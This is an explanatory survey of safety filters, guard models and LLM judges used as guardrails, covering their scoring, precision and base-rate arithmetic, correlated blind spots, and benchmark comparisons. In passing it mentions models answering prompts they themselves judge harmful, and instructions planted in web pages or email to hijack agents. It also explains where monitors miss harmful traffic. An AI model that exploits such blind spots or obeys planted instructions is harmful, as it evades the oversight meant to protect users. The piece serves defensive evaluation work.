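# Off-the-shelf safety filters and LLM judges as guardrails: what benchmarks, experiments and live use show

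## What safety filters and LLM judges are, and how they are scored

A safety filter automatically allows, blocks or flags the inputs and outputs of a product built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but it sometimes complies anyway, so companies that release a model to the public usually add a filter. The filter may be a cloud company's service, a smaller model with special training, or another large model with written instructions to judge each exchange. Which requests count as harmful depends on the product's policy, which is its set of written rules. A homework helper for children needs a different policy from an editing tool for crime novelists.

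### One request, followed through a product

An assistant can have two safety checks. The first reads the user's request before the main model does. If the request passes, the main model writes an answer and the second check reads it, usually together with the request, since a reply like "yes, about two grams" means nothing alone. Either the request or the answer can be harmful. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early filter of this kind from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from the zoo. The question is harmless, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

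Chat products tend to display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a filter that needs the finished answer comes too late to stop the first sentences. OpenAI's filtering service scores such a streamed answer only when the whole text is complete, according to its documentation, *Moderation*. The operator (the company that runs the product) must then hold the text back until the scores arrive or accept that the user has already seen it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter from Alibaba's Qwen team that avoids this delay by scoring each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears.

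Agents, which are models that use tools to search, send mail or run code, also need checks on the tool call, meaning the action and data that the agent proposes to send, and on the tool response, meaning whatever comes back. The response matters because a web page or an email may contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the agent to follow. Microsoft lets operators of agents inspect both. OpenAI's service reads the arguments of a tool call but not the tool's name or description. Models that reason in writing before they answer produce another text to check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that describes concealment methods in its reasoning and then refuses to explain how to hide mace from airport security.

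After a verdict, the operator must still choose whether to refuse, generate a new answer, mask a phone number, or send the case to a person. IBM's OneShield separates these two steps. Small detectors run in parallel, and a separate "policy manager" takes their findings and applies the masking or warning that the operator's rules require (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *OneShield*).

### Three families of filter

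A moderation service runs on the vendor's computers and returns labels and scores for the text or images an operator sends. OpenAI's free service returns one overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no label and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrated these scores to reflect the likelihood that the content belongs in the category. In the documentation's example, the service flags a still from a war film, with a score of 0.86 for violence. A film archive would want to keep that image despite the flag, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

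Microsoft's service works in grades. Microsoft sorts harmful text into hate, sexual, violence and self-harm, grades each at four levels from safe to high, and lets the operator choose the level at which blocking starts. Microsoft's default for text models in one of its hosting services is medium. (The documentation labels the low setting "least restrictive", which is the wrong way round: it flags the most.)

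The vendor of such a service writes the definitions, and the operator mainly decides how strictly to enforce them. The vendor also chooses the training data. For OpenAI's model, this includes de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples, according to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The vendor can also replace the underlying model. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibrating.

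A guard model is a language model trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. It takes in the conversation, along with instructions and usually a list of forbidden categories, and outputs a label. Some models also output the category. Makers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so operators can run it on their own machines. Meta's first Llama Guard has 7 billion weights. Google released three sizes from 2 to 27 billion with *ShieldGemma* (2024), and Qwen3Guard ranges from 0.6 to 8 billion and covers 119 languages and dialects.

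The maker of a guard model sets its policy through the examples it labels for training, and makers disagree. Llama Guard's policy has six categories. Under it, any reply to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm is a violation unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is entirely supportive. Qwen3Guard's policy includes copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which Llama Guard's does not. An operator who uses a guard model off-the-shelf, as its maker ships it and without retraining or tuning on the operator's own traffic, adopts these choices. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard so that an operator can put other categories in the prompt, with or without a few examples of each. The operator still has to test how far a model follows the new wording rather than its training.

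An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether an exchange or an action breaks a policy. The operator gives it the written policy along with the content, and it returns a verdict, often with reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with older classifiers, which never see the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Adding a rule therefore means retraining the classifier, whereas with a judge the operator only has to add the rule to the written policy.

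OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the families. Like a guard model, it has downloadable weights and was trained specifically to classify, but it applies whatever policy the operator supplies. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions of terms, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short borderline examples. It advises starting with 400 to 600 tokens, avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

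### From text to verdict

A guard model produces its verdict the way any LLM produces text, by predicting the next token. Software first inserts the conversation into a fixed template that states the task, the policy categories and the required answer format. The model then computes a probability for every possible first token of its reply. Because of its training, nearly all of the probability falls on two tokens, which are "safe" and "unsafe" for Llama Guard and "Yes" and "No" for ShieldGemma, which is asked whether the text violates a rule. The software converts the probability of "unsafe" or "Yes" into a score and blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

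*ShieldGemma* gives the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where *LL* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token, and *T* and *α* are settings that pull the score towards one half as they rise. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, the values in Google's own tests, the score is simply the share of "Yes" in the two probabilities. If the model gives "Yes" 0.30 and "No" 0.60, and scatters the remainder over other tokens, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets that text through, and the same filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks it.

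ShieldGemma is prompted separately for each type of harm, and the highest score becomes the overall score, whereas Llama Guard puts all the categories into a single prompt and lists the violated ones on the second line of its output. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial". The Qwen team trained stricter and looser models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then applied this label to cases where the models disagreed. Operators can block these cases in strict mode or allow them in loose mode. The guard model in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes out a numeric risk score, with 81 to 100 marking extreme risk, and operators can set any blocking threshold on that scale.

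Under ShieldGemma's template, the model answers "Yes" or "No" first and then explains its answer step by step. The score comes from the first token, so the explanation can't affect it. A judge that reasons in writing gives its reasoning before its label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally describes this procedure, in which the prompt combines the instruction, policy and content, the model writes its reasoning and a label, and the operator compares the label's probability with a threshold. The operator sets that threshold on validation data, which are labelled examples kept aside for the purpose, to reach a chosen level of precision or recall.

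Writing out its reasoning lets a judge work through exceptions, such as a rule that permits violence in fiction but not usable instructions, and gives reviewers something to read. It also takes longer, and if the operator lets the model sample its wording, as chat systems commonly do, the reasoning and the verdict can change between runs. Many operators ask a judge for only a 0 or 1, or for a short structured record. Unless they also collect the probability behind the answer, they have no threshold to adjust and must rewrite the policy to make the judge stricter.

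### Blocking a request or scoring a log

The same judge can check content while the user waits, or score logged answers afterwards for a dashboard. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* says that a check in the request path usually has a few milliseconds to run, and that teams treat its false alarms as product bugs because users see them. On that account, LLM judges are mostly suited to scoring logged answers. They can block in real time only where the product tolerates the delay, perhaps as the second stage of a cascade, judging the few cases that a fast first check leaves in doubt.

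NVIDIA, which sells filtering software, demonstrates a system that does both jobs in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. Guard models check requests and answers live, and an LLM judge later determines how many of 215 test interactions complied with the policy. NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times and having people label the cases where its verdicts differ. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal reasoning judge during the conversation without making the user wait, so the company can still step in.

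Much of the research on LLM judges is about scoring logs, and its results apply only partly to blocking. Scoring a log estimates the share of answers that are bad, and that estimate can be right even if the judge wrongly flags some answers, as long as it wrongly passes about as many others. When a judge blocks answers, these errors don't cancel out, because each one affects a particular user. Users may also reword a request until the judge lets the answer through, which doesn't happen when scoring a log.

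### Recall, false alarms, precision and F1

Suppose people have labelled 200 requests by hand and a filter has then judged each one.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Harmless | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, 8 of 80, or 10%. The false-alarm rate, which research papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, 18 of 120, or 15%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, 72 of 90, or 80%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision falls as harmful requests become a smaller part of the traffic.

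F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.85, which papers often report as 85. F1 is convenient for ranking filters but rather poor for choosing one, because it gives a missed suicide threat the same weight as a blocked recipe and leaves out the 102 harmless requests that the filter correctly let through.

All these figures are calculated at one threshold. Suppose the operator lowers it, and the filter now catches 76 harmful requests but also blocks 36 harmless ones. Recall rises to 95%, the false-alarm rate doubles to 30%, and F1 drops to 0.79. A crisis line might well prefer the lower threshold. To avoid depending on a single threshold, researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect filter. They can calculate it only for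 filters that return a score rather than just a label.

Some published scores use whichever setting scored best, but an operator has to fix the setting before the traffic arrives. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", the F1 at the best threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calculates Qwen3Guard's averages using the better of strict and loose mode on each test set.

### How a public test set comes about

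Someone collects or writes a few hundred to several thousand texts, chooses a policy, and has each text labelled under it. For ShieldGemma, Google used a language model to generate most of the texts, spread evenly over types of harm, topics and uses such as emails or reports. Three raters then labelled each text, and the majority decided. Inan and colleagues started from requests that people had written to provoke an earlier assistant, had one of Meta's own models answer them, and had an in-house team that specialised in provoking models do the labelling. Both teams split one labelled collection into a training part and a test part. A good score on the test part shows that a filter can handle similar texts under the same policy. Such a test contains very little distribution shift, which is the difference between the text a filter was built or tested on and the text it receives in use.

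Systems face a harder test on datasets their makers did not collect. ToxicChat holds about 10,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's moderation set has 1,680 texts from the open web, which Google's team says resemble neither user prompts nor model responses. XSTest pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones to check whether a system refuses too much. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts on subjects such as suicide and fraud. Because all of them are harmful, the set can be used to measure recall but not false alarms.

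*TRACE* describes a recent test set of 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe. Wu and colleagues drew harmful prompts, many of them disguised by one of ten attack strategies, from one public collection, and harmless prompts from another that records real conversations. Four models wrote reasoning and answers to the prompts, and three larger models voted on whether each text was safe, quoting a passage to justify each vote. People relabelled only the texts for which no model in the majority had quoted a passage that was actually in the source. A high score therefore reflects agreement with the three larger models more than with human readers. Because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, a filter might also separate some of them by style rather than content.

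A filter can lose points on a test set for applying its own rules correctly if the people who labelled the set used different rules. Google's team faced this problem when testing ShieldGemma on OpenAI's set, which includes self-harm, a category ShieldGemma does not predict separately. They dealt with it by giving the model OpenAI's definitions instead of Google's for that test.

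## What follows when harmful requests are rare

Most of a filter's alarms can be false in use, even when the kind of text and the policy are the same as in its tests. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen when harmful requests make up a much smaller share of the traffic than of the test set.

Call the base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful) *π*, recall *R* and the false-alarm rate *F*. The filter correctly flags a share *πR* of all requests and wrongly flags a share (1 − *π*)*F*. Precision is therefore

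$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If a product receives a million requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8% (900 of 10,890 flagged requests). On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter has a precision of about 99% and an F1 of about 0.94.

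Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise precision to 64% and leave about 500 false alarms a day.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 88.7% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 64.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 15.3% |

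(Recall is 90% throughout.)

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for invented citations, points out that this favours cautious tools when the thing they look for is rare. A low base rate can even reverse a ranking by F1. Suppose a more cautious filter than the one above catches only 60% of harmful requests but has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Its F1 is lower on the half-harmful test set (0.75 against 0.94) but higher when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful (0.57 against 0.15).

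Computer security researchers described this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that there was still no clear understanding in the field of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

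Tests of filters for language models mostly ignore the base rate, which is the share of inputs that are harmful in actual use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations of systems that look for attacks or other anomalies in an agent's behaviour. Attacks and anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. One detector that the team trained ranked an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one.

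LLM judges also lose precision when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a judge prompt released by Meta, on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. With an open-weight Llama model, the judge flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude, almost entirely because Claude raised fewer false alarms.

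In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector for prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. It scored an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. They calculate that its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, would drop from 89% when 1 in 10 inputs is an attack to 7% when 1 in 1,000 is.

All these projections assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the filter moves from the test set to live traffic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that these two rates carry over and precision does not, which is right as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless cases stay the same. But the detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions built to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could be from 4% to 12%, depending on the mix of these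 harmless sessions.

The improvement from 8% to 64% also depended on removing false alarms without losing recall, but raising the threshold usually reduces both. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a safety classifier held to a 1% false-alarm rate caught 40% of harmful cases when it answered directly and only 14% when it reasoned in writing first, although reasoning improved accuracy overall. The 90% recall in the worked case is therefore optimistic. With 40% recall, fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct.

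### False alarms add up

Running several filters on each request, or one filter on each of an agent's many steps, makes harmless users more likely to set off a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate of *F* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* checks is 1 − (1 − *F*)^*k*. A product that uses five filters with 1% false-alarm rates, and blocks whatever any of them flags, would therefore block 4.9% of harmless requests. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the judge that approves its coding agent's actions has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, about 55% of sessions with 200 checks would have at least one false alarm.

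Correlated errors lower both figures. If all five filters flag the same harmless requests, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses, the combined rate stays close to 1%. The agent still averages 0.8 false alarms per session whatever the correlation. But if the judge repeatedly flags one project's unusual commands by mistake, that project's sessions will have many false alarms and most others will have none.

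In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), Liu, a university researcher, measured this kind of clustering. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks and ran fifteen injection detectors on the 339 harmless tool outputs. Three of the detectors each flagged about 30% of the outputs. If errors were independent and every task had the same number of outputs, each of the three would have flagged at least one output in 70% to 74% of the tasks. The actual figures were 69% for ProtectAI v2, 60% for PIGuard and 54% for Meta's Prompt Guard 1. All three ran on the same tasks, so the differences between them come from how their false alarms cluster or, with only 97 tasks, partly from chance.

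The only check on the 55% figure is rough and comes from Anthropic, the seller. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic customer story, reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts contained a block, whether correct or mistaken. If every block was a false alarm and each check had an independent 0.4% chance of producing one, the 10% rate would correspond to about 26 checks per session. The story doesn't give the number of checks per session, so we can't tell whether the rate was below 55% because sessions were short or because false alarms clustered in a few of them.

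### Filters that share blind spots

Operators stack filters to catch more harmful requests, an approach known as defence in depth. Five filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1 in 100,000, but only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this reasoning for AI safety in general.

Suppose instead that half of each filter's misses are requests that no filter on the market recognises, perhaps because they are in a rare dialect, and that the other half are independent from one filter to the next. A second filter then cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.3%, a third cuts it to just over 5%, and a fourth and fifth barely lower it further. Each extra filter can still add new false alarms.

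In a two-stage cascade, the second check reads only the requests that the first one flagged. In the worked case, that is 10,890 requests, 8% of them harmful. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it clears all but 100 of the false alarms, and precision rises to 89% while recall falls to 81%. If it flags the same harmless requests as the first, the operator pays for a second check that removes no false alarms.

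The evidence is against guardrails failing independently, though most of it comes from outside content filtering. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces the question back to Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written versions of one program did not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when each model is more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An operator who replaces two mediocre judges with two excellent ones may therefore end up with judges that share more of their mistakes.

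Using a different type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with models built to return decisions on how well text meets written criteria. The two types tended to be wrong on the same items, and combining them in a cascade gained little.

The evidence most closely related to guardrails comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tested seven defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The defences tended to fail together. Most of this association, between 71% and 83% depending on the method, arose because some harmful behaviours were harder to defend against than others. This leaves open how much an operator could gain by choosing a better combination.

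### Why misses go unseen

The operator in the worked case can measure precision by having people read a few hundred flagged requests. The operator can also bound the false-alarm rate without labelling anything. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the rate can't be much higher than the share of all requests that the filter flags, which is 1.09% here and can be read off a dashboard. Wrongly blocked users may also complain.

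Recall is much harder to measure. The 100 harmful requests that got through are among 989,110 that passed, or about 1 in 9,900, and the people who sent them have no reason to report them. To collect 100 harmful requests by randomly sampling all traffic, the operator would have to label about 100,000 requests, which would take about 1,700 hours at a minute each. The resulting estimate of recall would still be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

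The labellers also face the base-rate problem. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, a sample of 10,000 requests that the filter passed, with one real miss among them, will also contain about ten false ones.

Operators therefore look for misses where they expect to find them, for instance among requests that scored just under the threshold or that a second filter flagged. This takes less work, but it overlooks harmful requests that the first filter scored low and the second filter also missed. Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls from its employees to measure auto mode's false alarms, but only 52 real actions to measure its misses. It took these from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With 52 cases, a measured miss rate can easily be off by ten percentage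 points.

If a test of *n* independent trials finds no failures, one can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because the probability of *n* successes in a row at a failure rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

A filter that catches all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests may still miss 3% of similar ones. A filter that flags none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest may still have a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. A perfect score on XSTest therefore can't distinguish the filter with 8% precision from the one with 64%. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.05%, a filter would have to flag none of 6,000 harmless prompts. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 0.4%.

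Finding no harmful requests in a sample of live traffic is weak evidence that a filter works. If reviewers read 3,000 requests that the filter let through and find nothing harmful, the rule lets them conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passed requests are harmful. In the worked case, that would be true with no filter at all. The rule also assumes that the trials are random draws from the traffic in question, so it does not apply to 3,000 variations on one template or to an attacker looking for a gap.

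### What the arithmetic leaves open

Operators rarely have a good estimate of the base rate the formula needs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% for malicious requests to deployed chatbots, 80 times the rate in the worked case. At 8%, 89% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Either base rate may be realistic for some product, since the share of harmful requests depends on who uses the product and what its policy forbids.

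How often harmful requests occur also differs by type of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies models' failure rates in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These estimates are coarse, but they can change which failures look most serious, because a 1% failure rate means more failures in a common category than in a rare one.

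An operator can estimate the base rate, *π*, from the share of requests flagged, *q*, using *π* = (*q* − *F*)/(*R* − *F*), where *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate, but the result is extremely sensitive to *F*. With 1.09% of requests flagged and recall of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 1% implies that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. If the false-alarm rate is 0.9% instead, the estimate more than doubles, and at 1.05% it falls by more than half. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through almost the same case for deepfake detection, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates.

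Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The filter in the worked case wrongly flags 11 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth having only if a miss does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. A filter for bomb-making instructions may well meet that condition, and one for mild profanity probably doesn't. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with the flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a bank, which can accept more false alarms if a flag leads to a phone call before a large transfer than if it blocks a routine call.

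If people review the flags, low precision may also reduce the number of real cases they catch. Axelsson believed, but did not test, that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms, even when there are few enough to investigate.

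## Comparisons of filters on public test sets

Companies that make filters tend to publish comparisons in which their own filter comes first. White Circle, which sells moderation models, built the *CircleGuardBench* test and reports that its two models beat ShieldGemma, Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's tools on every key metric. *ExpGuard* (2026) introduces a test set and a guard model for finance, medicine and law. The model has an F1 of 93 on the test set's prompts, compared with 84 for the next best model.

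IBM's claim is stronger because IBM didn't build the test, GuardBench. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled it from 40 datasets in five languages. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, and that the best four scored 85% or 86%. Models from Nvidia and Meta, the only other companies in the top ten, scored between 76% and 82%. IBM doesn't name the scoring metric.

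Tests by other groups also tend to put Granite Guardian near the top. They disagree widely about many of the other filters.

### Fourteen open guard models

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download. All three work at Domyn, an AI company with no model in the comparison. They combined four public datasets into 79,331 texts, 55% of them harmful, and ranked the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The table shows six of the models, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

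| Guard model | Size (billions of weights) | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | 8 | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 | 69% | 77% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 25% | 81% | 7% |

The top-ranked filter flagged almost half of the harmless texts. Ranking by recall favours strict filters, and a filter that flagged everything would come first with 100% recall. On this set it would also have an F1 of 0.71, higher than 8 of the 14 models.

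Qwen3Guard leads because Harsh and colleagues counted its middle label, "controversial", as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth. Its false-alarm rate would then have been about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, and it would still have caught nearly twice as many harmful texts. Qwen3Guard is therefore better than gpt-oss-safeguard at telling these harmful texts from the safe ones, but more than half of the gap in recall between them (84% against 25%) comes from how strictly each filter was set.

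About 85% of the items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Harsh and colleagues labelled these items harmful if they scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity filter. For most of the test, recall therefore measures agreement with another filter. Each score is also an average of the scores for the opening and the words that followed it, while the guard models appear to have read only the opening.

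Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the harmful items in this collection, but 92% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 93% in StrongREJECT, two sets written to test whether models refuse. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 20%, 81% and 83% respectively. The finding that large guard models miss up to 75% of unsafe content therefore applies mainly to offensive web text, and much less to requests for help with a crime. The labels don't explain all the misses, though. On BeaverTails, which people labelled, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 36% of the harmful texts, while Qwen3Guard caught 95%.

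Harsh and colleagues also report a slightly positive correlation (0.21) between model size and detection, although they describe it as inverse. With 14 models, the correlation can't be distinguished from zero.

### Harms outside the usual list

Most public test sets contain violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also known as GuardSet-X, tests how filters handle the rules of particular professions. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that break each rule, and a model wrote a harmless counterpart to each text on the same topic. The set has over 100,000 items, about half of them harmful, and a filter can't tell which are harmful from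 the topic alone.

The study tested 19 filters. Virtue AI, an AI security company, helped fund it and employs two of its authors. The table shows recall for seven of the filters in four of the areas tested.

| Filter | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |
| OpenAI's text-only moderation model | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
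| OpenAI's newer multimodal model | 15% | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 28% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 66% | 76% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85% | 77% | 64% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 90% |

Microsoft's filter scored zeros because its four categories are the usual ones listed above, and a request for help with insider trading fits none of them. Amazon's results show that a commercial service can score higher. *ExpGuard* reports the same pattern from a separate test, in which OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, all had an F1 below 1% on prompts about finance, medicine and law. Perspective API, which came close to last in that test, supplied most of the labels that Harsh and colleagues used as the standard in their comparison.

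Recall can also make a filter look better than it is here. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of the harmful items in law, but its F1 of 57 implies a precision of about 50%. Flagging items at random would give the same precision on a set that is half harmful.

The 1-billion version of Llama Guard 3 had recall and F1 close to 50% in every domain, as random guessing would. This weakens Kang and colleagues' argument that small guard models can beat large ones, which they base partly on that version having a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (0.485 against 0.423).

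Scores also vary widely within a domain. On rules taken from Instagram, the 19 filters had an average F1 of 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. Later versions of Llama Guard covered more kinds of content but did not improve on all of them. Between the first and fourth versions, the average F1 on the Instagram rules rose from 0.29 to 0.61, and the F1 for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, but the third version did better than the fourth on hate speech.

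### Asking a general model instead

The main case for LLM judges comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety centre in Paris. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised filters on the market with six general models, which they asked whether a prompt was harmful. Their test, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts and over 5,000 disguised ones, and combines detection and false alarms into one score. GPT-4 came first with 0.93. All six general models scored higher than the best specialised filter, Nvidia's NeMo (0.82), although the lowest led by only 0.005.

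The gap was widest on plain harmful requests, which should be easy to catch. Averaged over 11 types of harm, GPT-4 caught 85% of them, the commercial filter Lakera Guard 67%, Llama Guard 4 63%, Prompt Guard 5%, and the open-source filter LLM Guard less than 1%. These averages come from the results by type of harm because two column headings in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability, and that specialised filters have mostly learned the surface patterns of known attacks.

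They also found that general models often answer prompts that they themselves classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large for more than half. An operator could therefore block some harmful requests by asking the main model to judge each request before answering it, without buying a second system.

The comparison favoured general models more than it appears to. Prompt Guard is built to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, so it isn't designed to catch a plain question about making a bomb. NeMo, the best "specialised" filter, used GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it was also an LLM judge. Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma were not tested. GPT-4 first sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless before two experts reviewed the sorting, so the labels may favour the winning model, although the team kept a separate evaluation set to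 limit this.

CeSIA withdrew part of the conclusion in a follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On 1,400 plain requests, 300 of them harmless, Qwen3Guard did best, catching 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. The best general models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the small Ministral 3B, caught 93.5% and 92.9%, which was not significantly different statistically from Qwen3Guard. Guard models had improved, or at least the comparison now included good ones, and they were also faster.

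General models also did better on jailbreaks, with higher median recall on three of four datasets and a median false-alarm rate of 14%, against 50% for specialised detectors. Lakera Guard caught 95% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues had labelled harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as harmless, so detectors designed to flag the wrapper were scored as raising false alarms. The order was reversed on prompt injection. PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 92% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69%. The general models were at a disadvantage in this test because their prompt was about harm and didn't mention injection.

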